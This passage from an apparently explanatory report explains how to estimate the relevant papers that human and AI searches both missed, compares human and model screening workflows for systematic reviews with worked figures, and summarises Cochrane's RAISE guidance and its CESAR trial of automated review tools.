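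The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, so that a paper on the expert's list is as likely as any other to be on the model's. It also assumes that both lists sample the same set of relevant papers. Both assumptions can fail if the expert and the model use different criteria.

Suppose a topic has 600 relevant papers, of which 200 are foundational and 400 match the project's keywords. The expert picks 120 foundational papers and 40 keyword papers, while the model picks 10 and 160. Even if their choices within each group are independent, they will share only about 22 papers. The formula then gives 160 × 170 / 22, or about 1,240, roughly twice the true number. Because the expert and the model favor different kinds of papers, their overlap is small, and the formula overestimates how many relevant papers both have missed.

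Shared habits cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Suppose 300 of the 600 papers are easy to find and 300 are hard, and each side finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each list has 270 papers, and they share about 195, so the formula gives a total of about 370. The two lists together contain about 345 papers, so the search looks nearly complete.

The formula still works when experts list only the most important papers, as long as the model is equally likely to find important and unimportant ones. That wasn't the case here, because Deep Research found a much larger share of the experts' highly cited papers than of their recent ones. The estimate of 1,480 is therefore best read as a sign that there may be many more relevant papers, not as a count of them.

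The method suits screening better because people and models judge the same records by the same written criteria. Suppose a person finds 170 relevant records, a model finds 180, and 160 are on both lists. The estimated total is 191 relevant records, and the two lists together contain 190. People and models probably both miss the hardest cases, so a careful team would treat 191 as a minimum.

### Where to put the model

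A review team can use a model as a second reader, as a first filter, or as an extra source of papers to add to those a person selects. The table compares these workflows for 10,000 records, 200 of them relevant. It assumes that a person finds 87% of the relevant records and wrongly accepts 5% of the irrelevant ones, that the model finds 95% and wrongly accepts 10%, and that the mistakes of people and the model are independent. The last column replaces this model with one that finds only 41% of the relevant records, the average for the newer models in the software engineering test.

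| Workflow | Abstracts people read | Records kept for full reading | Relevant records lost | Lost with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no model | 10,000 | 664 | 26 | 26 |
| Two people, keep what either accepts | 20,000 | 1,152 | 3 | 3 |
| Model as second reader, another person settles disagreements | 11,400 | 312 | 6 | 30 |
| Union of one person's and the model's choices | 10,000 | 1,620 | 1 | 15 |
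| Model as first filter, then two people keep what either accepts | 2,340 | 282 | 13 | 119 |

Using a model as a first filter saves by far the most reading, but the two people who screen the remaining studies never see what it rejects. If the model is good, missing some relevant studies may be acceptable for a quick overview of a field. The weaker model would reject more than half of the relevant studies.

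A good model used as a second reader replaces most of the second person's work. A weak one can do harm because it disagrees with many of the first person's correct choices, and the person who settles the disagreements will sometimes wrongly side with the model. In this example, the team would miss more relevant studies than one person working alone.

The union keeps every relevant study the person found, so adding even a weak model cannot lower recall. However, it requires reading more full texts, which take much longer than abstracts. It also helps less if the person and the model miss the same studies. If all ten of the good model's misses were among the person's 26, the union would miss ten studies instead of one.

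A union of two models is cheaper, but it may add little. Huotala and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Thode and others in which a pair of models reached 99% recall with 27% precision, while the best single model reached 98% recall.

Combining the human and AI lists also helps when searching an open pool of papers. In the physics study, most of the papers that only Deep Research listed were relevant. For a short reading list, though, the combined list is only a set of candidates that someone still has to rank by a single stated criterion. The best place to start a discussion is with the papers that only one side picked.

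### Cochrane's guidance and its trial

Cochrane points reviewers to the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*, a webinar from October 2026, presented the expectations for people who use AI in reviews and introduced a framework for the "responsible handover" of a tool to the people who will work with it. When Cochrane chose tools for its own trial, it gave double weight to how well a tool fitted the RAISE recommendations and how well its makers had tested it.

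Other Cochrane guidance is similarly cautious. According to Yesil Science, Cochrane's rapid reviews group wants human experts to stay involved. Birmingham City University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the literature review process* quotes a technical supplement to the Cochrane Handbook, which says that language models "should be used cautiously" for searching and in addition to other methods. This advice fits the union better than the first filter, although it is about finding records, not screening them.

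Researchers outside Cochrane also expect people to stay involved. In December 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* reported on a paper from Oxford and Imperial College London. The paper estimated that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, but said human oversight would still be necessary.

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished reviews, where researchers compare a model's decisions with those humans made earlier. Cochrane's CESAR trial will test tools while review teams are at work. In *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) argue that this trial is necessary. In a 2022 survey, 89% of respondents had used an automation tool for reviews, but many had stopped using tools, mainly because they knew too little about how well the tools performed. In October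 2026, Tahmasebi and colleagues wrote that there was still no reliable evidence of how well they perform in real working conditions.

CESAR's design comes from drug trials that test several treatments against one shared control group. Cochrane says it will cover about 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews. The control is the usual process with people only, which the trial will compare with semi-automated and fully automated methods, according to slides hosted by the National Academies. The organisers can drop a tool that performs badly or add a new one without restarting the trial, which is useful when models go out of date within months.

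The protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The team will measure recall, precision, how long people take, and whether a tool gives the same answers when it repeats a task. They will also assess the impact of errors, which recall can't capture because it counts every missed study equally, whether or not its absence changes the review's conclusion.
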